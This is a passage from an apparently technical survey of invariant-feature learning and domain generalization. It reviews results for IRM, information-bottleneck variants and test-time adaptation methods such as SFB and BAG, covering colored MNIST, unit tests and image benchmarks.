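In experiments on versions of colored MNIST and of Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds, GRIT raised the average accuracy in unseen environments for all eight training objectives tested. In 15 of the 16 comparisons, it also did better than a penalty on differences between the predictions for the two members of a pair. That penalty acts on every direction in which the members differ, including directions in which they differ only because of noise. Both methods received the same pairs, so the comparison measures the effect of removing directions rather than penalizing them, separately from the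 benefit of having pairs.

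## What the experiments show, and the part played by training

Ahuja and colleagues tested ERM, IRM, IB-ERM and IB-IRM on problems with fully informative invariant features and problems with partially informative ones. The results mostly follow this division. But in several tests, the spurious features take no new values at test time, so exact ERM should have succeeded on the fully informative problems. The trained model's failure there seems to come from how gradient descent learns from limited data, which the theorems don't cover.

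### The linear unit tests

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) introduces three small problems with known solutions. By default, each has five invariant features, five spurious features and three training environments with 10,000 examples each.

- Unit test 1 (regression): The label is the average of five quantities, each a random linear function of the invariant features plus noise. The spurious features are noisy effects of the same quantities. The variance of the invariant features and of the label noise is 0.1, 1.5 and 2 in the three environments.
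- Unit test 2 (cows and camels): The animal features are close to 0.01 for cows and −0.01 for camels, and their sum determines the label. The background features are close to 1 for grass and −1 for sand. The background matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of the examples in the three environments.
- Unit test 3 (classification): The invariant features average 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other in every environment. The averages of the spurious features are random, different in each environment and typically about ten times larger.

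The test data follow the same equations, except that randomly shuffling the spurious features across examples removes their correlation with the label. An oracle, whose training data are also shuffled, shows how low the error can get.

Ahuja and colleagues followed the same procedure. For each method, they tried 20 random settings and kept the one with the lowest error on held-out data from the training environments. They repeated this 50 times with new data. The table gives the average squared error for unit test 1 and the average error rate for the other two.

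| Problem | Training environments | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test 1 | 3 | 13.36 | 11.15 | 12.96 | 11.68 | 10.42 |
| Unit test 1 | 6 | 33.74 | 23.04 | 32.03 | 25.66 | 22.21 |
| Unit test 2 | 3 | 42% | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unit test 2 | 6 | 37% | 46% | 2% | 43% | 0% |
| Unit test 3 | 3 | 48% | 48% | 49% | 48% | 1% |
| Unit test 3 | 6 | 33% | 14% | 26% | 19% | 1% |

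In unit test 1, the invariant features are partially informative, and the invariance penalty helps, as the theory predicts. With three environments, IRM closes three quarters of the gap between ERM and the oracle, while IB-ERM closes only 14%. The theorem for linear regression requires more than 20 environments for ten inputs, so IRM does better here than its guarantee suggests. With six environments the ranking is the same, but the errors vary greatly between runs because the extra environments can have variances from 0.01 to 10.

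Unit test 3 is also partially informative. With three environments, every method does little better than guessing. This fits Rosenfeld and colleagues' result that IRM needs more environments than there are spurious features. With six environments and five spurious features, IRM's error falls to 14%, though with a standard deviation of 18 points between runs. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* reports that its method matches the oracle once there are more than five environments, while IRM needs more. The paper's method also matches the oracle on unit test 2 with only a few environments.

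*A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* (2021) shows that, on other small problems, slight changes to the best regression weights can make IRMv1 unstable, and that it can then generalize worse than ERM.

### Why ERM fails on cows and camels

Unit test 2 is the fully informative problem. Its results with three environments are weaker confirmation of the theory than they appear, because the theorem on the failure of ERM concerns new values of the spurious features, which shuffling doesn't create. The training data also contain about 900 exceptions, such as cows on sand. A linear classifier that classified every training example correctly, including these exceptions, would make almost no mistakes on the shuffled data.

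The size of the errors suggests that IRM instead learned to use only the background. A classifier that did this would get 3% of the training examples wrong. On the shuffled data, its error would be 43%, 50% and 42% in the three environments, or 45% on average. Aubin and colleagues report exactly these errors for IRM, and the average is the same in the 2021 results. ERM does only slightly better. Neither method found a classifier with zero training error, so the choice between such classifiers can't explain the result.

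Aubin and colleagues point out that the animal features require large weights, which are hard to reach with gradient descent or most kinds of regularization. With the logarithmic loss, the best classifier that uses only the background gives scores of about 3.5 or −3.5. To outweigh them, each of the five animal features needs a weight of about 70. The background features produce the same scores with weights of 0.7.

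The variance penalty probably helps by keeping the scores small. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a value within the range Ahuja and colleagues searched, the best background classifier gives scores of only about 0.38. Weights of about 8 on the animal features are then enough to outweigh the background. A penalty on the weights themselves would not have this effect, because it would discourage the large weights that the animal features need. The bottleneck may therefore succeed by making training easier, rather than by choosing between equally accurate classifiers as in the theorem.

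Another set of results for the same problem supports this reading. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* reports an error of 2% for ERM with three environments and 0% with five or more. On the scrambled version, ERM's error falls from 8% with three environments to 0% with ten. Because the problem is the same, different training settings probably account for most of the difference from the 42% in the 2021 paper. IRM's error is again about 46%, so its failure is more consistent than ERM's.

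IB-IRM should do as well as IB-ERM on this problem, but with six environments its error is 43%. The standard deviation is 11 points, about what we would see if three of the 50 runs had reached zero error and the rest had done no better than IRM. IB-IRM has two penalties to tune with the same 20 random settings, so the search may have missed good combinations. Turning each penalty on and off in the six-environment tests showed, as expected, that the invariance penalty alone helped most in unit test 1, the bottleneck helped most in unit test 2, and both helped in unit test 3.

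### Colored digits

For the two versions of colored MNIST, Ahuja and colleagues tuned the penalties once with held-out data from the training environments and once with data from the test environment, which a learner would not have in practice. They tried 25 settings for each method. The table shows test accuracy when the held-out data made up 5% of the total. The last column is for a model trained on images whose colors were uncorrelated with the label.

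| Version | Data for tuning | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | No correlation in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate-shift, ten classes | Training environments | 60.3% | 61.5% | 71.8% | 71.8% | 99.0% |
| Covariate-shift, ten classes | Test environment | 61.3% | 62.0% | 71.7% | 71.9% | 99.0% |
| Original, two classes | Training environments | 17.2% | 16.5% | 17.7% | 18.4% | 70.4% |
| Original, two classes | Test environment | 16.8% | 67.0% | 50.2% | 67.7% | 70.4% |

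On the covariate-shift version, where the invariant features are fully informative, both bottleneck methods gain more than ten points over ERM. The standard deviations are about one point over five runs, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But it closes only 30% of the gap to the model trained without the color correlation, so the network still depends heavily on color with the bottleneck.

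As in unit test 2, the test environment contains no new colors. If the random colors in the second training environment come from the same ten, about 1,800 of the 40,000 training images have a color that belongs to another digit, or about 20 images for each wrong pairing of digit and color. With unlimited data, exact ERM would have to classify all these pairings correctly, so it would also succeed in the test environment. A real network can classify 95.5% of the training images by color alone and has few examples from which to learn the exceptions. Training also lasted only 2,000 steps of 128 images each, or about six passes through the data if each batch mixes both environments.

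The experiment also applies the bottleneck in a different place from the theorem, which limits the entropy of the output. Ahuja and colleagues tried the variance penalty on the output but found it much more effective on the 256 values in the layer before it, so they reported results for that layer. These results support the general idea of a bottleneck more than the exact method analyzed in the theorem.

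On the original version, which is partially informative, the results depend almost entirely on the data used for tuning. When tuned on held-out data from the training environments, every method scores between 16% and 19%, far below chance. Color predicts the label better than the digit does in those environments, so choosing the settings with the highest held-out accuracy selects models that rely on color. Increasing the held-out share to 20% did not raise any method's score above 20%.

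IRM and IB-IRM reach about 67% accuracy only when the penalty strength is chosen using data from the test environment. Arjovsky and colleagues tuned IRM in the same way in their original experiment, and Ahuja and colleagues call this a limitation of all current approaches on the dataset. The experiment shows that some penalty strength gives a good predictor, but not that a learner could find that strength without test data.

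IB-ERM's 50.2% accuracy is chance level for two classes. The standard deviation over 30 runs is 0.5 points, about what random variation in 10,000 test labels would produce for a model that always gave the same answer. A strong variance penalty probably made the output nearly constant, whatever the image. Tuning on the test environment would favor such a model over one that uses color and scores 17%. The table therefore gives no evidence that IB-ERM learned to use the digit.

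This difficulty with tuning depends closely on how informative the invariant features are. If they are fully informative, the best invariant predictor is also as accurate as possible in the training environments, so it is at no disadvantage on held-out data from those environments. If they are only partially informative, a model that uses spurious features can do better on those data, and ordinary tuning then favors a weaker invariance penalty.

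### Photographs

Ahuja and colleagues also tested the methods on Terra Incognita and on COCO with colored backgrounds, both of which they assume to be fully informative. The table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation across runs.

| Dataset | Runs | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | 3 | 49.8% ± 4.4 | 54.6% ± 1.3 | 56.4% ± 2.1 | 54.1% ± 2.0 |
| COCO | 4 | 22.7% ± 1.0 | 18.5% ± 10.2 | 31.7% ± 2.4 | 25.1% ± 1.0 |

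These tests are closer to the theorem's setting because the spurious features take new values. The COCO test images have background colors that never occur in training, and a new camera location in Terra Incognita has its own background. IB-ERM has the highest average accuracy on both datasets. On COCO, its lead over ERM is large compared with the variation between runs. On Terra Incognita, the result covers only one test location, and IB-ERM's lead over IRM is less than two points in three runs.

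IB-IRM again does worse than IB-ERM, by more than six points on COCO. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning would allow more weight on the bottleneck. This is plausible, since they did no tuning for COCO and gave both penalties a weight of 1, but they did not test it here.

### Why gradient descent uses unnecessary features

Vaishnavh Nagarajan and colleagues, in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ask why ERM uses a spurious feature it does not need. To exclude easier explanations, they assume that the invariant features determine the label and have the same distribution in every environment. The spurious feature takes only two values in training and is independent of the invariant features given the label. The learner receives the features unmixed. ERM can still fail under these restrictions, for two reasons.

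The first, which Nagarajan and colleagues call geometric skew, affects the max-margin classifier. This classifier has the shortest weight vector of all those that give every training example a score of at least 1 in favor of its correct label. When they trained such classifiers on MNIST digits, using many random features of each image, the weight vector grew longer as they added examples. They suspect, but do not prove, that larger samples contain more difficult examples.

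Because the exceptions to a spurious correlation are few, a shorter weight vector is enough to classify them. The max-margin classifier can therefore use the spurious feature for most of the data and a small set of invariant weights for the exceptions. Let $r$ be the length of the shortest invariant weight vector that fits the exceptions, divided by the length of the shortest one that fits all the data. If the spurious feature is −1 or 1, its weight satisfies

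$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{spu} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If $r$ is 0.04, the spurious weight is at least 0.6. For an example that agreed with the correlation, reversing the spurious feature then lowers the score by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify the example if its score was 1. If $r$ is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. As the correlation gets stronger, the exceptions become rarer and $r$ falls, so the classifier relies more on the spurious feature.

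Similar effects appear in neural networks. In one experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to photographs and made its color correlate with the class during training. Accuracy fell by at least 10 points when this correlation changed. In another, they tinted most pictures of cats and dogs blue and the rest green, with no correlation between tint and animal. Accuracy fell by at least 20 points when all the test pictures were green. They attribute this drop to a less visible correlation between the label and a difference between two color channels.

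The second reason, statistical skew, affects gradient descent even when the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature. To isolate it, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every training image, one that followed the spurious correlation and one that went against it. They duplicated the first kind until it outnumbered the second by ten to one. Duplicates don't change which classifier has the largest margin, but the network trained on them was more sensitive to changes in the spurious feature.

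The two-bit example shows how this happens. Write the features and labels as −1 and 1, and let the spurious feature agree with the label with probability $p$. At the start of training, all examples have the same loss. Gradient descent therefore increases the spurious weight at $2p-1$ times the speed of the invariant weight, or 0.8 times for $p = 0.9$. Later steps correct this, but they become smaller as the loss falls. With the exponential loss and weights that start at zero, the exact solution is

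$$w_{inv} + w_{spu} = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad w_{inv} - w_{spu} = \ln\big(1 + 2(1-p)t\big).$$

Here $t$ is training time, roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The difference between the two expressions, $2w_{spu}$, approaches the constant $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, while their sum, $2w_{inv}$, grows like $2\ln t$. The ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight therefore falls only as $1/\ln t$, so halving it late in training requires roughly squaring the training time.

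### How the bottleneck speeds up training

The variance penalty changes these dynamics. Write $x$ for the sum of the two weights and $y$ for the invariant weight minus the spurious one. Ahuja and colleagues show that, under the IB-ERM objective,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2p\,(e^{-x} - 2\gamma x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = 2(1-p)\,(e^{-y} - 2\gamma y).$$

Both $x$ and $y$ approach the same finite value, where $e^{-x} = 2\gamma x$, so the spurious weight approaches zero. With the penalty, the remaining distance to the solution eventually shrinks by a constant factor per unit of time, whereas without it, the gradient toward the solution fades as the loss shrinks.

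The theorem gives an upper bound on the time IB-ERM needs to reduce the ratio of the weights to any chosen level, and a lower bound on ERM's ratio at that time. For $p = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.58$, IB-ERM's ratio is at most 0.001 by time 2,575, while ERM's is still at least 0.09. Solving the equations directly gives the following ratios.

| Training time | ERM | IB-ERM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
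| 10 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.26 | Below 0.001 |
| 2,575 | 0.15 | Below 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 | Below 0.001 |

IB-ERM's ratio falls to 0.001 by about time 17, far sooner than the theorem guarantees. At time 100, ERM already classifies all four combinations of features correctly, but it still makes mistakes when the spurious feature has the wrong sign and a size of 3.9 or more.

The speed advantage alone does not explain the results on colored digits, where the network has many layers and the data are limited. As an earlier example showed, the variance penalty can also favor a shortcut if the stable feature varies within each class. The theorem covers only the bottleneck, and Ahuja and colleagues leave its combination with the invariance penalty to future work.

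### Independent tests

The gains on real images have been hard to reproduce. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* tests IB-IRM on five datasets from DomainBed, a standard collection for measuring accuracy in environments excluded from training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Stated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
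| ERM | 73.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| IRM | 78.5 | 83.5 | 64.3 | 47.6 | 33.9 | 61.6 |
| IB-IRM | 77.7 | 85.8 | 70.9 | 43.4 | 35.1 | 62.6 |

IB-IRM's average is slightly below ERM's, but the averages are not reliable enough for a close comparison. The stated average for ERM is 63.3%, but its five figures average 62.5%. The stated average would fit a VLCS accuracy of 77.5%. IB-IRM's result on OfficeHome is also surprisingly high, and is identical to the paper's result for IB-IRM combined with SWAD, which averages the network's weights during training. With SWAD, ERM averages 66.9% and IB-IRM 65.1%.

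IB-IRM does worse than both ERM and IRM on Terra Incognita, although it beat ERM by four points in the 2021 paper. The 2021 test used a single held-out location, which may explain the difference. The later comparison does not retest IB-ERM, which did best on these photographs in 2021.

The same paper varies the strength of the bottleneck on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 100, which the paper gives as IB-IRM's default, lowers average accuracy from 88.1% to 75.8%. Almost all of the loss comes from sketches, where accuracy falls from 82.6% to 44.1%, and cartoons, where it falls from 82.4% to 75.9%. Accuracy on photographs hardly changes.

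The paper's explanation is that a bottleneck can discard useful invariant information. Suppose either an animal's fur or its outline is enough to identify it in the training pictures. A strong bottleneck favors keeping only one of them, and a classifier that kept only the fur would fail on sketches. The linear theorem rules this out by assuming support overlap, which a sketch without fur violates.

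Newer comparisons also find little benefit from the invariance penalty on such datasets. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) keeps a pretrained network fixed, so that differences between methods come from their objectives rather than from how well they train the network. ERM and IRM then have average accuracies within half a point of each other on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average accuracies of 59.8% for ERM and 52.2% for IRM on four datasets, with tuning on the training environments. Its figure for IRM on Terra Incognita is 38.7%, nearly nine points below the one in the table above, which suggests that IRM's results depend heavily on training and tuning.

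Results on text data are similar. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which deals with shifts between data sources, describes a 2021 case study in which IRM hardly improved on ERM at judging whether one sentence follows from another. It also cites a 2024 study by Yoshida and Naganuma that is more favorable to the bottleneck, finding that IB-IRM's confidence estimates were consistently accurate across environments. Accurate confidence estimates are useful, but they do not show that the model makes fewer mistakes.

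The tests with artificial spurious features in the previous section give the bottleneck more support, though not consistently. Adding the bottleneck improved IRM's accuracy in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, but on Deng and Jia's version of the original colored MNIST, IB-IRM's accuracy was much lower than the 68% reported in the 2021 paper.

Penalty strength may explain part of this variation. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) tests thirteen invariance methods on digits with a bright marker that correlates with the label in training and has the opposite correlation in the test. With several methods, the model relies less on the marker over a range of penalty strengths and still recognizes the digits about as well as ERM does. Stronger penalties can also destroy information about the digits, and with IRM this damage began relatively early. A learner would have to find the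 useful range without data from the test environment, and none of the four methods managed that on the original colored MNIST.

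## Using the information that invariant features leave out

In the partially informative case, even a learner that finds the invariant features perfectly loses some accuracy, because it ignores other features that help predict the label. Several methods try to recover this accuracy by adapting to the environment where the predictor will be used.

### The cost of ignoring the other features

The original colored MNIST shows how large this loss can be. The table gives the accuracy of three classifiers as the rate at which color and label disagree varies.

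| Copying error | Digit only | Color used as in training | Digit and color used in the best way for that environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 75% | 10% | 90% |

On the training data, it is best to follow the color whenever it conflicts with the digit, but this works badly when the copying error is 90%. A classifier adjusted for the reversal could invert its color-based predictions and be right 90% of the time. Using only the digit therefore lowers accuracy by 15 points when the copying error is 10% or 90%, but loses nothing when the color is random. Methods that delete spurious features, such as GRIT, give up this accuracy.

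When the invariant features are fully informative, the rest of the input adds no information about the label, so ignoring it loses nothing. The background might still help a network that has learned to recognize the shape imperfectly.

The best way to use the color depends on the copying error in the new environment, which can't be determined from the training data alone. Labels from that environment would make it possible to estimate the error, but they are often unavailable. The methods below instead assume that some part of the data-generating process stays the same, and combine this assumption with unlabeled test inputs or with knowledge of which training environments resemble the new one.

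### Estimating class probabilities from an effect of the label

*Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) uses an effect of the label that arises in the same way everywhere. Suppose the label is whether a patient has a disease, and the input includes age and a blood marker that the disease raises. If the disease is more common at some hospitals, neither age nor the marker has a fixed relation to the label. But at every hospital, the marker may still average 2 in patients with the disease and 0 in patients without it.

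Now suppose the marker averages 1.5 among the 60-year-old patients at a new hospital. If a share $p$ of them have the disease, then

$$2p + 0\,(1-p) = 1.5, \qquad \text{so } p = 0.75.$$

The two class averages come from labeled training data and the overall average comes from unlabeled test data, so the calculation doesn't require any diagnoses from the new hospital. Repeating it for other ages gives a probability for each age.

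In general, the method relies on the factorization

$$P(Y^e = y \mid X_S^e = x) = \rho_y\big(x, \psi^e(x)\big).$$

Here $X_S$ is a chosen set of features, such as age, and $\psi^e(x)$ contains the average effect at $x$ in environment $e$. The function $\rho_y$ converts this average into a probability and is the same in every environment. With two classes, whose average effects are $g_1(x)$ and $g_2(x)$, the probability of class one is

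$$\frac{\psi^e(x) - g_2(x)}{g_1(x) - g_2(x)}.$$

The "partial invariance" in the title means that only $\rho_y$ has to stay the same, not the whole relation between features and label. It does not mean that the invariant features are partially informative.

Goddard and Xiang prove that the factorization holds under the following conditions:

- The label directly influences the effect, and the effect arises from its causes and from noise in the same way in every environment.
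- $X_S$ contains all the other direct causes of the effect and nothing that the label influences. If age also raises the marker, leaving it out would confuse a difference in age with a difference in disease.
- The average effect differs between the two classes. With $L$ classes, the method needs $L-1$ effects whose class averages form an invertible matrix.

They also assume that the features have the same support in every environment. A small difference between the class averages makes the estimate imprecise. An error of 0.1 in the test average changes the estimated probability by 5 percentage points if the class averages are 2 and 0, but by 50 points if they are 0.2 and 0.

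The method recovers only part of the available information because the classifier uses only the marker's average, so it makes the same prediction for every 60-year-old. If the marker varies around its class average with Gaussian noise of variance 1, a 60-year-old with a marker value of 0 has a 29% probability of having the disease, not 75%. Using each patient's value would lower the error rate among 60-year-olds from 25% to 13%.

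The features that meet the conditions are usually unknown, so the algorithm tries different choices of effects and of $X_S$. It picks the choice with the lowest sum of estimated test error and a penalty, which grows if the average difference between the actual and predicted effect varies across training environments. The number of choices grows exponentially with the number of features, so in large problems the algorithm can try only some of them.

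The guarantee is that, with high probability, the chosen classifier's test error exceeds that of the best classifier meeting the conditions by at most a sum of several terms. Some account for estimation error and the limited number of test inputs. Another measures how much the relation between class averages and probabilities changes from training to test, which nobody can check without test labels.

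In simulations with two classes and one suitable effect, the method was right about 95% of the time, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network. These data were generated to meet the method's conditions. Goddard and Xiang also used a light tunnel, a laboratory device in which sensors measure light from a colored lamp. The task was to predict whether the lamp's green component was low, medium or high. The environments differed in the range of green brightness, and each served once as the test environment. The neural-network version of the method did better than all the baselines in every test. None of these baselines adjusts to unlabeled test inputs, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the method from the benefit of having those inputs.

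### Letting a stable predictor supply the labels

Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, start with a predictor that uses only invariant features and let its outputs stand in for the missing test labels. Their method, stable feature boosting (SFB), adjusts to a new environment in four steps:

1. Use the stable predictor to give each unlabeled test input a probability of label 1, which serves as a pseudo-label.
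2. Train a second model to predict the pseudo-labels from the spurious features.
3. Correct the second model for the errors in the pseudo-labels.
4. Combine the two predictions by adding their log-odds and subtracting the log-odds of label 1 overall.

Let $\hat{Y}$ be a pseudo-label drawn at random with the stable predictor's probability, and let $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ be the shares of correct pseudo-labels among examples with true label 0 and 1. The correction in step 3 is

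$$P(Y=1 \mid X_{spu}) = \frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid X_{spu}) + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}.$$

This is the same calculation as in the blood-marker example, with the pseudo-label in place of the marker. The pseudo-label averages $\epsilon_1$ in one class and $1-\epsilon_0$ in the other.

In the original colored MNIST with equally common classes, the stable predictor gives label 1 a probability of 75% for the digits 5 to 9 and 25% for the others. Pseudo-labels drawn with these probabilities are correct 62.5% of the time. In the test environment, 40% of red images get pseudo-label 1, so the corrected probability is

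$$\frac{0.4 + 0.625 - 1}{0.625 + 0.625 - 1} = 0.1.$$

Red images there do have label 1 with probability 10%. The combined prediction for a red 2 is 4%, which is also correct. SFB can therefore learn that the relationship between color and label has reversed, and it can reach 90% accuracy even though the stable predictor's accuracy is only 75%.

SFB works under three conditions. The invariant features must have the same relation to the label in every environment, and they must help predict it in the test environment. The invariant and spurious features must also be independent given the label, so that errors in the pseudo-labels don't depend on the color. Eastwood and colleagues prove that SFB then approaches the best possible predictor for the test environment as the number of unlabeled inputs grows, provided the second model learns to predict the pseudo-labels.

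In principle the stable predictor can be weak, but a weak one needs far more data. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the share of red images with pseudo-label 1 changes the corrected probability by 4 points. If the stable predictor were right only 55% of the time, the same error would change it by 100 points.

The stable predictor also has to be calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities match the real frequencies. Eastwood and colleagues call the need for a predictor that is both stable and calibrated perhaps the greatest challenge in practice. In the 2021 experiments on the original colored MNIST, IRM found a good invariant predictor only with tuning on test data.

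The independence condition matters because unlabeled inputs are not enough to determine whether the invariant features are fully or partially informative. With a copying error of 10%, the color matches the digit in 70% of the images. The images would look the same if the color depended only on the digit and matched it 70% of the time. The digit would still predict 75% of the labels, but the color would add no further information about them. SFB would make the same predictions in both cases, following the color whenever it conflicts with the digit, and its accuracy would be 90% in the first case and 60% in the second.

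Labeled training data can show whether the independence condition holds in training. SFB penalizes features that violate it there, but the condition may still fail in the test environment. Eastwood and colleagues give other examples to prove that their theorem needs both this condition and an informative stable feature.

On colored MNIST, adaptation raised SFB's accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a model trained on labeled test data. In a synthetic problem that violates the independence condition, adaptation still raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%. They suggest that the violation may be weak in the test environment, or that a weaker condition may be enough for adaptation to work.

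The gains on real images are smaller. On PACS, adaptation improved accuracy by two to three points in each of the four domains. Adapting an ERM model with its own pseudo-labels, which are based on all the features, did not improve its average accuracy there, so access to test inputs alone does not explain SFB's gain. On Camelyon17, a medical dataset, all the methods did about equally well after proper tuning.

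### When the proportions of the classes change

SFB assumes that the probability of the label given the invariant features stays the same, which may be false if some classes become more or less common. Suppose a blurred outline occurs three times as often in photographs of cows as in photographs of camels. If the two animals are equally common, a photograph with this outline has a 75% chance of showing a cow. If only 10% of the animals are cows, the chance falls to 25%. The outline then doesn't meet the first section's definition of an invariant feature, even though it still occurs three times as often in photographs of cows.

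Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, build a method called BAG on this ratio. They assume that the object's features, or content $C$, depend on the environment only through the label, and that content and background $B$ are independent given the label. The prediction then splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(Y{=}1 \mid C, B) = \operatorname{logit} P(Y{=}1 \mid B) + \log\frac{P(C \mid Y{=}1)}{P(C \mid Y{=}0)}.$$

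The logit is the logarithm of the odds. The last term is the same in every environment, so BAG learns it in training and then keeps it fixed. The other term needs adjustment because it includes the effect of changed class proportions. For example, if 60% of the test pictures with a certain background show cows, the odds of a cow are 1.5 to 1. The blurred outline triples the odds to 4.5 to 1, which raises the probability to 82%.

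BAG adjusts the background term with pseudo-labels on unlabeled test inputs, much as SFB does. It also trains a separate background predictor for each training environment and gives more weight to the predictors whose environments resemble the test image's background. This may help when the content is too unclear to produce useful pseudo-labels.

Li and colleagues also prove that using the background lowers the expected logarithmic or squared loss if the background still depends on the label once the content is known. For features that are invariant as defined here, this is the partially informative case. They assume the learner can separate content from background. Their conditions for this include having at least one more environment than there are background variables, and they acknowledge that the conditions are hard to verify. With the three training environments in PACS, the result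 covers at most two background variables.

The table gives average accuracy on three image datasets. GMDG is a 2024 method that learns only from the training environments. The PACS results come from a small network, ResNet-18.

| Method | Uses unlabeled test inputs | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 78.0% | 67.6% | 40.9% |
| IRM | No | 78.3% | 67.2% | 33.9% |
| GMDG | No | 81.5% | 71.7% | 44.6% |
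| SFB | Yes | 81.2% | 69.6% | 43.5% |
| BAG | Yes | 83.4% | 72.0% | 44.8% |

BAG has the highest average on every dataset and beats SFB by one to two points. But GMDG, which doesn't use test inputs, trails BAG by only 0.3 points on Office-Home and 0.2 on DomainNet. The results don't show how much of BAG's gain comes from the background, because the methods differ in other ways.

### Invariance within groups of environments

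Another approach requires knowing which training environments resemble the new one, but it needs no test inputs. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance*, divide the training environments into groups and apply IRM within each group. They also use the term "partial invariance", meaning that a feature's relation to the label has to stay the same only within a group. As in Goddard and Xiang's work, the term describes a weaker requirement on the environments, not how informative the features are.

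A regression example from the later paper, *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, shows how this can recover information:

$$Y = X_1 + c^e X_2 + \epsilon, \qquad X_3 = Y + \zeta.$$

The number $c^e$ is 1 in some environments and −1 in others. IRM trained on all the environments keeps only $X_1$, because the effect of $X_2$ changes sign between them. Within a group where $c^e$ is always 1, IRM can also keep $X_2$ and still exclude $X_3$, a copy of the label whose usefulness depends on the other variances.

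Suppose $X_1$, $X_2$ and $\epsilon$ are independent with variance 1. The predictor that uses only $X_1$ has a mean squared error of 2. A predictor from the right group has an error of 1, and one from the wrong group has an error of 5. Choosing a group therefore lowers the average error only if the choice is right more than 75% of the time.

The theory assumes an oracle that identifies environments similar to a reference environment. In practice, dates or image tags have to play this role. The paper bounds the probability that IRM recovers a desired feature from the resulting group. Suppose there are 12 features and a group of three environments, and the weights of the other non-invariant features can take more than twice as many values as the desired feature's weight. The probability is then at least 86% if the environments in the group differ from the reference in at most one weight, and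 at least 60% if they differ in up to three. The result also requires an environment in which only the invariant feature and the desired one matter.

In one experiment, models trained on data about older houses predicted the prices of houses built between 1970 and 2010. Restricting the training data to the most recent environments lowered IRM's average squared error from 0.522 to 0.427. ERM's error also fell, from 0.475 to 0.431, so most of the benefit seems to come from choosing more relevant data. In the decade with the highest error, restricted IRM had an error of 0.873, compared with 0.963 for restricted ERM.

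Discarding environments leaves less data, so the paper also tests a version that trains on all of them but applies the invariance constraint only within the chosen group. On a task of labeling terms in computer-science papers, this version reached 81.2%, compared with 79.5% for IRM and 80.0% for ERM, with standard deviations of around one point over three runs. According to the paper, ERM should do better than both IRM and the paper's own method in the simplified model behind the theory, where the learner is given the features that cause the label.

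### When the invariant predictor is still the safer choice

Adaptation cannot improve the worst case if the other features add no information in some environment. In the colored MNIST table, the classifier that makes the best use of both features has a lowest accuracy of 75%, the same as a classifier that uses only the digit. With a limited number of test inputs, it would probably do slightly worse than the digit-only classifier when the color is random. The reason to adapt is therefore better accuracy in the other environments, which the worst-case standard ignores. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* explicitly departs from this standard.

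Without any information about the new environment, the designer has to choose in advance how a predictor will use the spurious features. The worst-case result from the first section then favors the invariant predictor, under the assumptions stated there. This can happen even when test inputs will eventually be available. For example, the first photograph from a new camera needs a label before there are enough photographs to estimate what has changed. Conditions may also change again after the model has adapted.

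An adapted predictor can also do worse than the invariant one if the part it assumes to be stable changes. Suppose the new hospital's device reads the blood marker one unit too high, so the class averages there are 3 and 1 instead of 2 and 0. If 25% of the 60-year-olds have the disease, the average is

$$3 \times 0.25 + 1 \times 0.75 = 1.5,$$

and the method by Goddard and Xiang still estimates 75%. If the relation between age and disease had stayed the same, a predictor based on age alone would have avoided this error.

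The experiments by Eastwood and colleagues include a similar failure. ACTIR, an earlier method, assumes that the label causes the features. On the synthetic problem where this assumption is false, ACTIR reached 43.5%, while IRM reached 69.6%.

A few test labels can reveal such errors. In the hospital example, diagnosing 20 of the 60-year-old patients would usually be enough to distinguish a disease rate of 25% from one of 75%.
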